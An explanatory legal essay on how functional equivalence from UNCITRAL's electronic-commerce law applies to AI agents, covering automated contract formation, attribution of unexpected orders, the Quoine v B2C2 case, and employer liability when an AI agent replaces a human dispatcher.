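# Where functional equivalence between human and AI agents breaks down in regulation

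## How electronic-commerce law made digital acts equivalent to paper ones

Functional equivalence is a method of adapting law to new technology. Lawmakers ask what purpose an existing legal requirement serves, then accept another means that serves the same purpose. The method comes from electronic-commerce law, where it settled when an email or a computer record could stand in for a signed sheet of paper. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through actions, such as buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. They now do things that employees, representatives and customers used to do themselves, so lawmakers have to decide when the same rules should apply to an AI agent and to a human in the same role. Functional equivalence was designed for a narrower problem, though lawmakers may be tempted to use it again because it worked before.

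### The obstacle of paper

By the 1980s companies were exchanging trade documents by electronic data interchange (EDI), the transfer of structured data between computers. Many national laws still required a contract to be in "writing", a party to "sign" a document, or a trader to present the "original". The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts texts to harmonise trade law between countries, took up the matter in 1984. According to the *Guide to Enactment* of its Model Law on Electronic Commerce (UNCITRAL, 1999), the secretariat reported in 1985 that computer records caused fewer problems as evidence in court than might have been expected, and that requirements for paper and signatures were a more serious obstacle. UNCITRAL recommended that governments review those requirements. Little changed, and the Norwegian Committee on Trade Procedures suggested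 this was because UNCITRAL had told governments that their laws needed updating but not how to update them.

Businesses meanwhile used contracts in which trading partners agreed in advance to treat each other's electronic messages as binding. But a private agreement cannot override a mandatory statute or settle the rights of third parties. Only legislation could do that, and on 12 June 1996 UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law, a template that each state may enact, adapt or ignore.

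Functional equivalence left existing statutes in place and added a rule about what would satisfy them. The drafters wanted to avoid making states repeal all their paper requirements or disturb the legal concepts behind them. They had also considered just broadening the meanings of "writing", "signature" and "original" to cover computer-based techniques, as earlier UN texts on arbitration and the sale of goods had done.

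### The method of the 1996 Model Law

The drafters identified a requirement, listed the functions it performed on paper, and turned the basic ones into conditions that a "data message" must meet. A data message is any information generated, sent, received or stored by electronic, optical or similar means. A message that meets the conditions gets the same legal recognition as the equivalent paper document.

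Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the functions. For "writing", the drafters found eleven reasons why national laws might require it, including evidence that the parties meant to bind themselves, a legible and permanent record, a form that tax authorities can audit, and a way to make the parties aware of the consequences of their actions. Requiring all eleven would have held email to a higher standard than paper, since even an easily altered pencil note or a forged letter counts as writing in some legal systems. UNCITRAL therefore treated writing as the lowest level of form requirement, below the signed document and the signed original, and required only that the information be "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". In practice, someone must be able to read it later, which includes keeping any software needed to open it.

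"Original" needed a different treatment, because its literal meaning makes no sense for electronic messages. If the original is the medium on which information was first fixed, the recipient of a data message only ever has a copy. The drafters looked instead at why traders insist on originals of such things as weight certificates and inspection reports. They do so because tampering is hard to detect in a copy. The function is integrity, and the condition in article 8 is a reliable assurance that the information has stayed complete and unaltered since it took its final form, endorsements and the ordinary changes of transmission and storage aside. Where the law requires someone to present the information, it must also be possible to display it. (Documents such as bills of lading, whose possession carries a right to goods, raise a further problem of uniqueness, which UNCITRAL took up at length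 in a 2017 model law on electronic transferable records.)

UNCITRAL deliberately limited the equivalence. The Guide acknowledges that a data message differs in nature from a paper document and does not necessarily perform every function that paper can. A message that meets the conditions cannot be challenged for its form, but it can still be invalid on any other ground. States may also exclude situations in which the purpose of a formality calls for exclusion, such as requirements to place warnings on certain products. At the same time, UNCITRAL did not want the new conditions to impose stricter or costlier security on electronic traders than paper traders had to bear.

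### A signature, step by step

Some countries have laws that make a sale of goods above a certain value enforceable only if the buyer signs. Suppose a restaurant owner in one of these countries orders two ovens covered by such a law from a supplier by email, types a name at the bottom, and later refuses to pay, arguing that there was no signature.

A handwritten signature identifies a person, confirms that the person took part in the signing, and ties that person to the content of the document. Depending on the document, it may also show an intention to be bound, or prove that the signer was in a certain place at a certain time. Article 7 of the Model Law keeps two basic functions by requiring a method that identifies the signer and indicates the signer's approval of the content. A typed name under the words "please deliver on these terms", sent from the signer's usual address, plausibly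 does both.

The method must also be "as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose" of the message, in the light of all the circumstances, and disputes are more likely to be about this condition. The Guide lists factors to consider, including the kind and size of the transaction, how often the parties deal with each other, the customs of the trade, insurance against unauthorised messages, and the cost of alternative methods. A typed name may well be enough for the restaurant owner's fifth modest order of the year, but for a very large first order a court might expect something harder to fake, such as a cryptographic signature. An agreement between the two sides about the method counts as one of the circumstances, but does not prove that the method was reliable.

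Such a flexible standard leaves the parties unsure until a judge rules, and it gives a reluctant buyer an argument even when nobody doubts who sent the order. UNCITRAL later addressed both problems. A 2005 convention added a safeguard against repudiating a signature method that has in fact fulfilled its functions, and later model laws allow a competent authority to designate reliable methods before anyone uses them (UNCITRAL, 2025). The convention also changed the second function of a signature from showing the signer's "approval" of the information, as in the 1996 text, to showing the signer's "intention" in respect of it. The newer word fits a witness, who signs a document without approving its contents.

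### Two neighbouring principles

UNCITRAL describes the Model Law as the first legislative text to adopt the principles of non-discrimination, technology neutrality and functional equivalence. Writers often conflate these principles, though they serve different purposes.

Under the non-discrimination principle, a court may not deny legal effect to the restaurant owner's order only because it came by email. It may still do so for any other reason, including the lack of a signature, and the principle does not settle whether a typed name counts as a signature. Functional equivalence provides a test for deciding this. Under technology neutrality, the people who write the test should not require or favour a particular technology, such as one brand of cryptography, that may be obsolete in ten years.

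A legislature can adopt one of these without the others. A statute that accepts only one type of electronic signature, for example, recognises a substitute for handwriting but is not technology neutral. In a paper on signature methods, UNCITRAL distinguishes such technology-specific laws from "minimalist" laws, which recognise all technologies that serve the specified functions reliably enough, and from two-tier laws. Under a two-tier law, every method can have legal effect, but methods that meet higher security requirements also create legal presumptions, for example about who sent the message. States often combine these approaches. Of the 23 states that answered UNCITRAL's 2025 survey, 16 described their law on electronic transactions and signatures as technology neutral, yet 11 said that their signature law required a specific technology or method. Most of the states clarified that this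 included two-tier presumptions. Functional equivalence was more settled, with 21 of the states applying it to writing, 20 to signatures and 17 to originals.

The distinction matters most where there is no paper practice to compare with. UNCITRAL (2026), in a note on consolidating its texts, observes that functional-equivalence rules presuppose a paper-based requirement in some other law. Website authentication, which assures visitors that a site belongs to whoever claims to run it, satisfies no such requirement, so UNCITRAL's rule on it is not an equivalence rule. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting likewise keeps non-discrimination but drops functional equivalence, because automation has no counterpart in a paper document. UNCITRAL invented functional equivalence, so its decision to drop it for automation is a reason for caution about applying the method to AI agents. It does not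 prove that the method must fail there, because UNCITRAL was comparing automation with documents, and an AI agent at least has a human counterpart.

### How far the Model Law reaches

In October 2026 UNCITRAL listed legislation based on or influenced by the Model Law in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. The second figure is larger because it includes the parts of some federal states separately, such as American states and Canadian provinces, which mostly enacted their own uniform acts influenced by the Model Law. UNCITRAL calls the list indicative because states can depart from the text and do not always report what they have done. The Model Law has also spread through trade agreements. In the dataset UNCITRAL used for its stocktaking, 42 agreements refer to keeping domestic law consistent with it, 28 of them in binding terms. It is also still used as a base for new drafting. In September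 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a model law on digital trade to replace its 2002 text, which had mainly helped members implement the 1996 UNCITRAL Model Law, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on a Canadian legal website.

### AI agents and the people around them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed the varying definitions of an AI agent in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary of the survey, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. The OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for larger systems, generally several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over a longer period.

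Booking a trip through an AI agent can involve several parties. Ana works for an engineering firm and has to visit a client in Lisbon. On a travel company's website, she asks for a flight and two nights in a hotel for under 700 euros. An AI agent searches airline and hotel sites, picks a combination, enters her details and pays with the firm's card.

The *model* is the trained software that interprets Ana's request and works out what to do next. It is one component of the agent, and the travel company could replace it without Ana noticing. A *developer* is anyone who builds the system, and there may be several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives separate guidance to model developers and agent developers. Here, the model developer is the laboratory that trained the model, and the agent developer is the software house that gave it instructions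 and connected it to the booking sites. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the agent to use, here the travel company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses the word for the entity that operates a system and serves it to users, and notes that this may not be the developer. If the engineering firm ran its own purchasing agent, it would be both the deployer and the customer.

The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Here it is the engineering firm, but it would be Ana if she were booking a holiday. The word comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and it fits AI agents only loosely. A human representative agrees to act for the principal and to accept the principal's control, whereas *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that an AI agent needs no such mutual assent. A human representative also doesn't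 usually come with limits built in by an outsider. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer as a third participant, who defines what the agent can do before the user asks for anything.

An *instance* is one running copy of the system, here the one handling Ana's trip. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by the user who started it and by its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. For most purposes, that means a single chat session. Ana's colleague would have a different instance, and the two could behave differently because they had received different instructions or an attacker had hijacked one of them. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once.

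### From two media to two kinds of actor

In 1996 the drafters could assume that the actor was a person. Article 7 concerns the signature "of a person" and compares two ways that person might sign. Computers that sent messages automatically already existed, and in the Guide UNCITRAL treated their messages as coming from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates. It warned against reading the Model Law as making a computer the subject of rights and obligations, and left any questions of agency to other law.

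Ana's booking raises the old question of whether an electronic booking is as good as a signed form. That question concerns two media for a human act, and the Model Law provides an answer. It also raises the new question of whether a booking by the AI agent should have the same consequences, and fall under the same rules, as a booking by Ana. Because this second question concerns two kinds of actor, answering it requires identifying the functions that a human performs. Statutes seldom spell these out because lawmakers had no reason to.

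One of the eleven reasons for requiring writing is that it can help the parties to be aware of the consequences of entering into a contract. UNCITRAL could leave that function out of its general test with little loss, because people could learn the consequences from terms on a screen as well as from terms on paper. Suppose the hotel in Lisbon offers a room on non-refundable terms and the AI agent accepts them. The terms are stored and anyone can retrieve them later, so they fully meet the condition for writing, even though neither Ana nor anyone else at her firm has read them.

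## Contracts made by machines: validity, attribution and unexpected orders

Contracts arise when parties express their will to each other, usually through an offer and an acceptance. An AI agent that accepts non-refundable hotel terms has no will that the law recognises, and the people it acts for may not know what it accepted. Lawmakers faced this problem well before AI agents existed, because companies were already using computers to place and accept routine orders. Their rules make it fairly clear that a contract can exist and who is bound by it, but they are much less helpful when the order is a mistake.

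Suppose Marek, the office manager of a roofing firm with eight employees, tells an AI agent to buy 10 safety helmets from a supplier's website at 30 euros each. The site has separate fields for single helmets and cartons of 100, and the agent enters 10 in the carton field. The supplier's automated sales system accepts the order for 1,000 helmets, which totals 30,000 euros. Nobody at either company looks at the order until the next morning, when someone at the supplier's warehouse calls Marek to arrange delivery.

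### Contracts that no human reviewed

The roofing firm might argue that there is no contract because nobody approved one. Under article 12 of UNCITRAL's 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in what the automated systems did. The article covers a person dealing with a program and, as with the helmets, two programs dealing with each other. The Convention applies only when the parties have their places of business in different states.

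American law had reached the same result earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has enacted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The term is a little misleading, because the official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it, not as an agent in the sense of agency law. The comments also mention the possibility that programs might one day act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt.

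The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) similarly provides that a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, but adds the condition that their action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test for attribution, so a court has to find one in other law.

UNCITRAL returned to the subject with the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The UN General Assembly recommended the law to states in a resolution adopted without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The law covers any computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention, including non-deterministic systems, which may produce different outputs from the same input. In the accompanying Guide to Enactment, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters avoided "autonomous" because it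 might imply that a system has an independent will. They wrote "action" instead of "decision" for the same reason.

Article 5 refines and expands the 2005 rule. Paragraph 1 protects the contract, and paragraph 3 protects each separate action in forming or performing it, such as an offer or an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. Paragraph 2 covers contracts that a system performs, whether or not it also formed them. The drafters made this paragraph optional because some legal systems already accept such contracts, and a special rule might imply that they would otherwise be invalid.

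Under all these provisions, the roofing firm cannot escape the helmet order just because no human approved it, but it may still object on any other ground. If its standing agreement with the supplier requires a human to approve orders above 5,000 euros, the missing approval could still defeat the order despite Article 5, because the objection rests on what the parties agreed.

UNCITRAL's non-discrimination rule is meant to avoid two regimes of contract law, one for contracts with human involvement and one for contracts without. Legislatures can still impose requirements on automated systems, such as human-centric design, for reasons specific to those systems.

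UNCITRAL left functional equivalence out of the Model Law, so it did not try to identify the functions of legal requirements built around humans or prescribe how an automated system might meet them. It expects the Model Law to operate alongside older statutes on electronic transactions, which may apply functional equivalence. So if a law required a signature on the helmet order, the 1996 test for signatures could still apply. But none of these texts provides an equivalent for a human buyer's glance at the quantity before placing the order.

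### The person who uses the system

Under article 13 of the 1996 Model Law, a message counts as a person's own if it came from an information system that the person, or someone acting on their behalf, programmed to operate automatically. This suited a company that had set up its own ordering software. But the roofing firm has programmed nothing. A laboratory trained the model, a software house built it into a purchasing agent, and a procurement service runs the agent for a monthly fee. UNCITRAL had such arrangements in mind in 2024, when it wrote rules for parties with limited control over the systems they use, which others design and operate.

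Article 7 of the 2024 law begins with whatever procedure the parties have agreed. The supplier's terms might provide, for example, that any order placed through a customer's account is the customer's order. If there is no such agreement, the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the Guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in the light of all the circumstances. A court may consider:

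- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself;
- who derived benefit or value from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- the usages of the trade and the practices between the parties.

The procurement service deployed the agent and controls much of how it operates, so the first two factors partly support attributing the order to the service. But the roofing firm chose the goods and the quantity, and it was going to receive the helmets. Under the Guide, the test is also not about who operates the system, since the operator may only be offering it as a service. The order is therefore almost certainly the firm's. Attribution would be harder if the service pooled the needs of many clients, picked the suppliers itself and earned a margin on each purchase, because control and benefit could then both point to the service, and the Guide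 does not rank the factors.

Marek typed the instruction, so on a literal reading he is the person who used the system. The system's actions can still be attributed to his employer, because article 7 leaves the law of agency in place and Marek was acting for the employer. UETA reaches the same result more directly. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own.

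Under article 7(3), a court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The firm's state of mind is irrelevant at this stage, so it need not have known about the individual operations that led to the order. The order for 1,000 helmets is attributed to the firm, just as an order for 10 would have been.

Attribution is ordinarily a first step towards liability, but it does not settle who bears the loss. Paragraph 4 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, including those on vicarious liability, which make employers answer for the wrongs of their employees. The article also does not affect any claim the firm may have against the procurement service for supplying a poor agent.

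### A special rule for unexpected orders

Under the Model Law, a business generally bears the risk of what its automated systems produce, but Article 8 limits this for unexpected actions. The supplier may not rely on the order if the roofing firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

The condition about the firm is objective, so a court would look at what a business in its position could have expected when the agent placed the order, given the type of transaction and the parties' earlier dealings. Information about how the agent works may also count, although UNCITRAL concedes that users may not readily understand it. An order a hundred times too large looks like a strong case. It would be weaker if the procurement service had warned its customers that the agent sometimes confuses pack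 sizes, or if the agent had made the same error before. As such errors become better known, users will probably find it harder to call them unforeseeable.

The other condition depends on what the supplier could tell. If the firm has bought 10 helmets a year for five years, a salesperson who saw the new order would suspect a mistake. If the firm is a new customer, an order for 1,000 is ordinary for a wholesaler, and the supplier can hold the firm to it. Where both conditions are met, the supplier cannot claim that a contract for 1,000 helmets exists, but article 8 does not turn the order into one for 10.

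The supplier can also avoid the problem, because article 8 applies only "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". A standard term making all automated orders final might be enough, subject to any mandatory law on such terms.

In its texts on electronic commerce, UNCITRAL generally tries to ensure that the same substantive law applies whatever the medium. It acknowledges that article 8 departs from this approach, because the article is by nature "medium-specific" and applies only to automated contracting. If Marek had made the same slip on a paper order form, the firm would have had to rely on the general law of mistake. In that sense article 8 is an agent-specific rule, since it would not apply if a human had done what the machine did.

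UNCITRAL justifies the article by arguing that automation may make errors more likely, because more technical problems lie outside the user's control. Many of the drafters felt that a separate provision was unnecessary and might interfere with basic concepts of domestic law or with established trade usages. Others said that it would be useful in some jurisdictions, and the compromise was to make the article optional. Where a state adopts it, the ordinary law of mistake is still available.

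If the order stands, the firm cannot excuse a failure to pay solely by blaming the software. Under Article 10, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a rule of law solely because it used an automated system, and the Guide extends this to breach of a binding contract. The article also applies to the supplier. If the law requires certain safety information with every helmet and the sales system leaves it out, the supplier is responsible. The drafters had also considered requiring operators to ensure that their systems comply with the law, but they dropped this duty when their attention shifted from operators, who may be third parties, to the contracting parties. Article 10 therefore does not require anyone to supervise an agent.

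### Intention and knowledge

Article 8 depends partly on what the supplier knew, but the supplier's side of the sale was also automated, and no employee saw the order before the system accepted it. The same difficulty arises with other rules of contract law that depend on what a party intended or knew, and requirements of reasonableness and good faith can also involve a party's state of mind.

The drafters discussed a separate rule to guide courts on this point. One suggestion was that courts could determine a party's state of mind from how the system was designed, such as its programming, and from the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The drafters left the rule out because existing legal requirements, and the situations in which they apply, vary so much. Judges were to identify the relevant factors in each case.

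That caution is understandable, because a general formula could easily have produced bad results in some legal systems. But it left a gap where an AI agent differs most from a human employee. A human sales clerk who accepts an order also sees it, and may realise the customer has made a mistake. To write an equivalence rule, the drafters would have had to say what an automated system must do in place of noticing such mistakes.

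### Mistake between programs: Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal had already faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the "market-making" trades on it, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. The dispute arose from a mistake on 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but overlooked the necessary changes to its own quoting program. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the supply of orders ran down.

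On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Once it had used up the cheaper offers, the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was itself short of market data. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of that program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it would always have a figure to use. In 13 trades B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

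Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible, so it argued that the contracts were not binding because the customers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of law, if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Article 8 of the later Model Law is easier to satisfy than either rule because it requires neither actual knowledge nor unconscionable conduct.

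Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. The majority rejected this as "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to trade through programs without knowing whether a contract would form or on what terms, and had not bargained for a right to review the result. The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, asking whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of that. What the programmer or the person running the program learned later, up to the moment of contract, also counts, because otherwise someone could discover the mistake and profit by letting the program run.

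The judgment quotes two commentators, Low and Mik, who saw a dilemma. If only knowledge at the moment of contracting counts, anyone who trades through an algorithm is immune from the law on unilateral mistake, because no human on that side knows about the contract. But it seems unrealistic to say that a programmer knew of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority answered that the programmer need only have contemplated the type of mistake, not its details.

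On the evidence, Boonen had not. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not concern a term of the contract. Both programs had worked as intended, and the customers' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly too. The trades stood, and Quoine had breached the contract by cancelling them.

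Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the mistake was not about a term, but would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity. He considered what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they happened. In his view, any human trader would have seen that they resulted from some fundamental error, as Boonen did the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". No relevant third party had acquired rights in the meantime, and the trades were easy to reverse. To the majority, however, the surprise in Boonen's email suggested that he had not planned to exploit such a breakdown.

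In effect, the judges disagreed about whether the law should replace the human observer whom automation had removed. Mance replaced that observer by asking what a human would have noticed. The majority held that the parties had given up that safeguard when they chose to trade by algorithm. The majority's reasoning is persuasive for professional traders, who need to know that a completed trade is final and can write their own limits into their software. It is less persuasive for a roofing firm that asked an agent for 10 helmets and never thought about giving up a right of review.

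The firm would probably still lose under the majority's test. Its position is better than that of Quoine's customers in one respect, because quantity is a term of the contract and its agent did not do what Marek asked. But whoever programmed the supplier's system presumably wanted it to sell helmets, not to exploit buyers' mistakes. Mance's approach gives the firm a better chance, at least if the supplier knows it as a small customer and has not yet dispatched the goods. But an order for 1,000 helmets is much less obviously a mistake than a price 250 times the market rate.

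The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which do only what a programmer has specified. If the supplier's sales system were itself an AI agent built on a language model, it would be hard to identify a programmer whose knowledge mattered. The laboratory that trained the model knew nothing about helmets, and the software house may have written only general instructions. The majority also referred to the person running the program, which might help because the supplier at least knows its customers. But if the two agents agree the sale in a few seconds, nobody at the supplier is likely to learn anything relevant before the contract forms.

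### Typing errors

UETA and the 2005 Convention both contain a remedy for people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. Under article 14 of the Convention, which UNCITRAL proposes to carry over into a consolidated text, a natural person who makes an input error in a message to another party's automated system may withdraw the part containing the error, but only if the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person, or the party they were acting for, must also give notice as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods.

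Section 10 of UETA gives an individual a similar right and requires them to take reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the other side so instructs. The parties cannot exclude this right by agreement. Sellers therefore have a good reason to show customers a confirmation page.

If Marek had typed 10 into the carton field himself, on a site with no confirmation page, the firm could have used these rules. It cannot use them for the agent's order, because no natural person made an error in the message to the supplier. The result would be the same if Marek had mistakenly told his agent to buy 1,000, because he would have made the error in an instruction to the firm's own system, not the supplier's. The input-error rules protect no one when two agents deal with each other. Article 8 might fill part of the gap in states that have enacted it. Separate payment rules would govern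 any dispute over the card payment.

A legislature could extend the right of withdrawal to orders by AI agents, but the condition about correcting errors would need more thought. A confirmation page works for Marek because he knows how many helmets he wants and sees the number again before he confirms. An agent that has misread the carton field may misread the page the same way and confirm the order. The supplier would then have complied with the rule without making correction any more likely. A better equivalent might be a message to Marek, or a separate program that compares the order with his original instruction. Without some such condition on the buyer's side, sellers would pay for the errors of badly designed purchasing agents.

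One part of section 10 can apply to a transaction between two programs. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have revealed to the other. Suppose the firm and the supplier had agreed that both systems would check each order against the customer's usual quantities, and only the firm's system did so. The firm could then argue that it can avoid the order. But the provision covers changes and errors in transmission between the parties, and the supplier could reply that the figure of 1,000 arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

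### Enactment of the 2024 law

UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of treaties and model laws, issued on 1 September 2026, lists no enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting. This is weak evidence that no state has enacted it, because the overview's columns for model laws stop at the 2022 text. A separate UNCITRAL (2026) review of the previous year's activities lists the model laws that states enacted in 2025, and the Model Law on Automated Contracting is not among them. The 2005 Convention has been adopted more widely. It was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted the new Model Law, and more than 30 had enacted its substantive provisions. For now, therefore, a court hearing the helmet dispute would most likely combine an older rule on validity with its own country's law of mistake.

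The 2024 provisions may reach national law by other routes. The Commonwealth's model law on digital trade is meant to help member states adopt them along with other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw. According to *Notes from UNCITRAL*, an account by the legal research centre ICLRC, UNCITRAL's secretariat has also included them in its draft consolidation of the e-commerce texts, and state delegations supported further work on that draft in 2026.

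The UNCITRAL secretariat suggests in its note on the draft that the attribution rule could also serve as a default outside contracts. The draft would cover trade-related services, including dealings with customs authorities. If states accept the suggestion, the rule that attributes the helmet order to the roofing firm could also apply to a customs declaration that the firm's agent files.

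## Treating an AI agent like a human employee or representative

The rules on automated contracts cover parties who chose to deal with each other, but an AI agent can also harm people who made no such choice. Suppose a lift company employs a dispatcher, Tom, to read fault reports and decide which lifts need an engineer the same day. A caretaker reports twice that the doors of one lift are closing too hard. Tom marks both reports as routine, and a week later the doors break the wrist of Samira, a visitor. Tom was careless, but the company had trained and supervised him properly.

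In England and many other countries, Samira could claim compensation from the company. The company is vicariously liable for Tom's work even if it was not at fault itself, so she would have to prove only that Tom was careless and that his carelessness caused her injury.

Suppose the company has replaced Tom with an AI agent, which reads the same two reports and makes the same decision. The agent is not a person in law, so it cannot commit a wrong that the company would be liable for. Samira may have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the agent, which is hard when she has never seen its records. If the company was as careful with the agent as it had been with Tom, there may be no carelessness to prove.

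### The case for equal liability

Samira's injury is the same in both cases, and so is the company's benefit from the work. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, thought the law should therefore treat her the same way. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), it objected that existing rules may give victims of new technology less compensation than victims "in a functionally equivalent situation involving human conduct and conventional technology". It proposed that anyone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent as for the human, and called this the "principle of functional equivalence". It reasoned that people who gain by handing work to a helper should not escape liability by choosing a non-human one.

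Unequal liability could also distort business decisions. If replacing Tom made the company liable for fewer injuries, it would have a reason to replace him even with a system that did the job slightly worse, and injured visitors would bear part of the loss. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott generalised this concern into a principle of AI legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between people and AI systems that do the same task. He applies the principle to tax as well. An employer pays payroll taxes on a worker's wages but not on a machine's output, so a company may automate a job even when the worker does it more efficiently. Neutrality can also favour machines. Abbott argues that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, may discourage companies from using machines that are safer than people, and he would judge such machines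 by a negligence standard instead.

Equal treatment does not always help the victim, because countries differ in when they hold a company liable for its human helpers. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies notes that a German employer can avoid this kind of liability by proving that it selected and supervised the employee with due care. The lift company could prove this for Tom, so equal treatment would help Samira little in Germany. In Austria, she would generally have to show that the helper was unfit for the job or that the company knew the helper was dangerous.

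The result may also depend on which human the court compares the AI agent with. If the lift company had hired an outside call centre to handle fault reports, many legal systems would hold the call centre, rather than the lift company, liable for its staff's conduct. Polish law, for example, holds a principal strictly liable for the culpable conduct of a subordinate, but lets a principal who entrusted the work to a professional escape liability. An AI agent that a vendor runs as a service resembles the call centre at least as much as it resembles Tom. If a rule of equivalence doesn't name the human counterpart, companies could dispute which one applies.

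Lawmakers could instead make it easier for Samira to prove that the company was at fault. The expert group suggested duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. It also wanted producers to build in logging, and courts to presume the missing facts in the victim's favour if the logs were absent or withheld. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) doubted this would help with smaller claims. A company can avoid the presumption by handing over the logs. The victim must then pay an engineer to interpret them, which may cost more than a claim for a broken wrist is worth.

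The group proposed strict liability for operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm in public spaces, such as drones. Bertolini and Episcopo criticised the line between high and low risk as too vague for anyone to know in advance which rule applied. They also objected to treating doctors, financial firms and drone operators alike merely because they all use AI. This second objection applies less to the human-helper rule, because it uses whatever rule already governs people in each field.

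### The benchmark when machines do better than people

In many countries, vicarious liability requires the helper to have done something wrong. A court can compare a human dispatcher with a reasonably careful one, but the right comparison for an AI agent is less obvious. The expert group discussed this without reaching a final conclusion. It thought the most convincing answer was to judge the AI by the human standard until the technology outperforms people at preventing harm, and after that by the performance of comparable technology on the market.

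The group's example was a surgical robot. If the robot makes a 10-centimetre cut where a human surgeon would have made a 5-centimetre one, misconduct is easy to establish. If the robot's cut is 4 centimetres long and the best robots would have needed only 3, the patient has still done better than with a human surgeon. The court would then ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine. Here the exception leaves the hospital worse off than equivalence would, because a human surgeon who made the 4-centimetre cut would have done nothing wrong.

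In other situations the exception could hurt victims, because a lawsuit concerns a single decision, and an agent that outperforms people on average can still get that decision wrong. Suppose that out of 10,000 dangerous reports a year, human dispatchers carelessly mark 50 as routine and the AI agent makes the same mistake with 10. Samira's report is one of those 10. A careful human would have noticed that the caretaker had complained twice, so she would win under the human standard. If the court compares the agent only with similar technology, and the company bought the best agent available, she may get nothing.

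The expert group wanted a benchmark that would not discourage companies from using safer machines. But the human standard would not obviously discourage them here. A company that pays for each careless mistake would pay for 10 injuries instead of 50, so it would still have a strong reason to switch. It would make more sense to keep the human standard as a minimum and raise it where better technology is available. The group's surgical example is consistent with this approach, since it treats a cut twice as long as a human's as misconduct regardless of how well the robot usually performs.

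### Work that people and AI do together

So far the agent has replaced Tom completely. Suppose instead that it sorts the reports, Tom corrects some of its choices, and it adapts to his corrections. After a few months, nobody may be able to tell whether the decision about the lift doors came from Tom, the agent, or their adjustments to each other.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that the law should treat human and AI contributions as functionally equivalent when reasonable record-keeping cannot separate them. They say this can happen because modern AI systems have "fluid agency", meaning that their behaviour is partly random, changes as they interact with a user, and adapts to new contexts. They propose equivalence as a practical default, without implying that people and machines are morally equal. In copyright, for example, the person who directed the work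 would be presumed to be its author if they kept records of the process and certified that they had reviewed the result.

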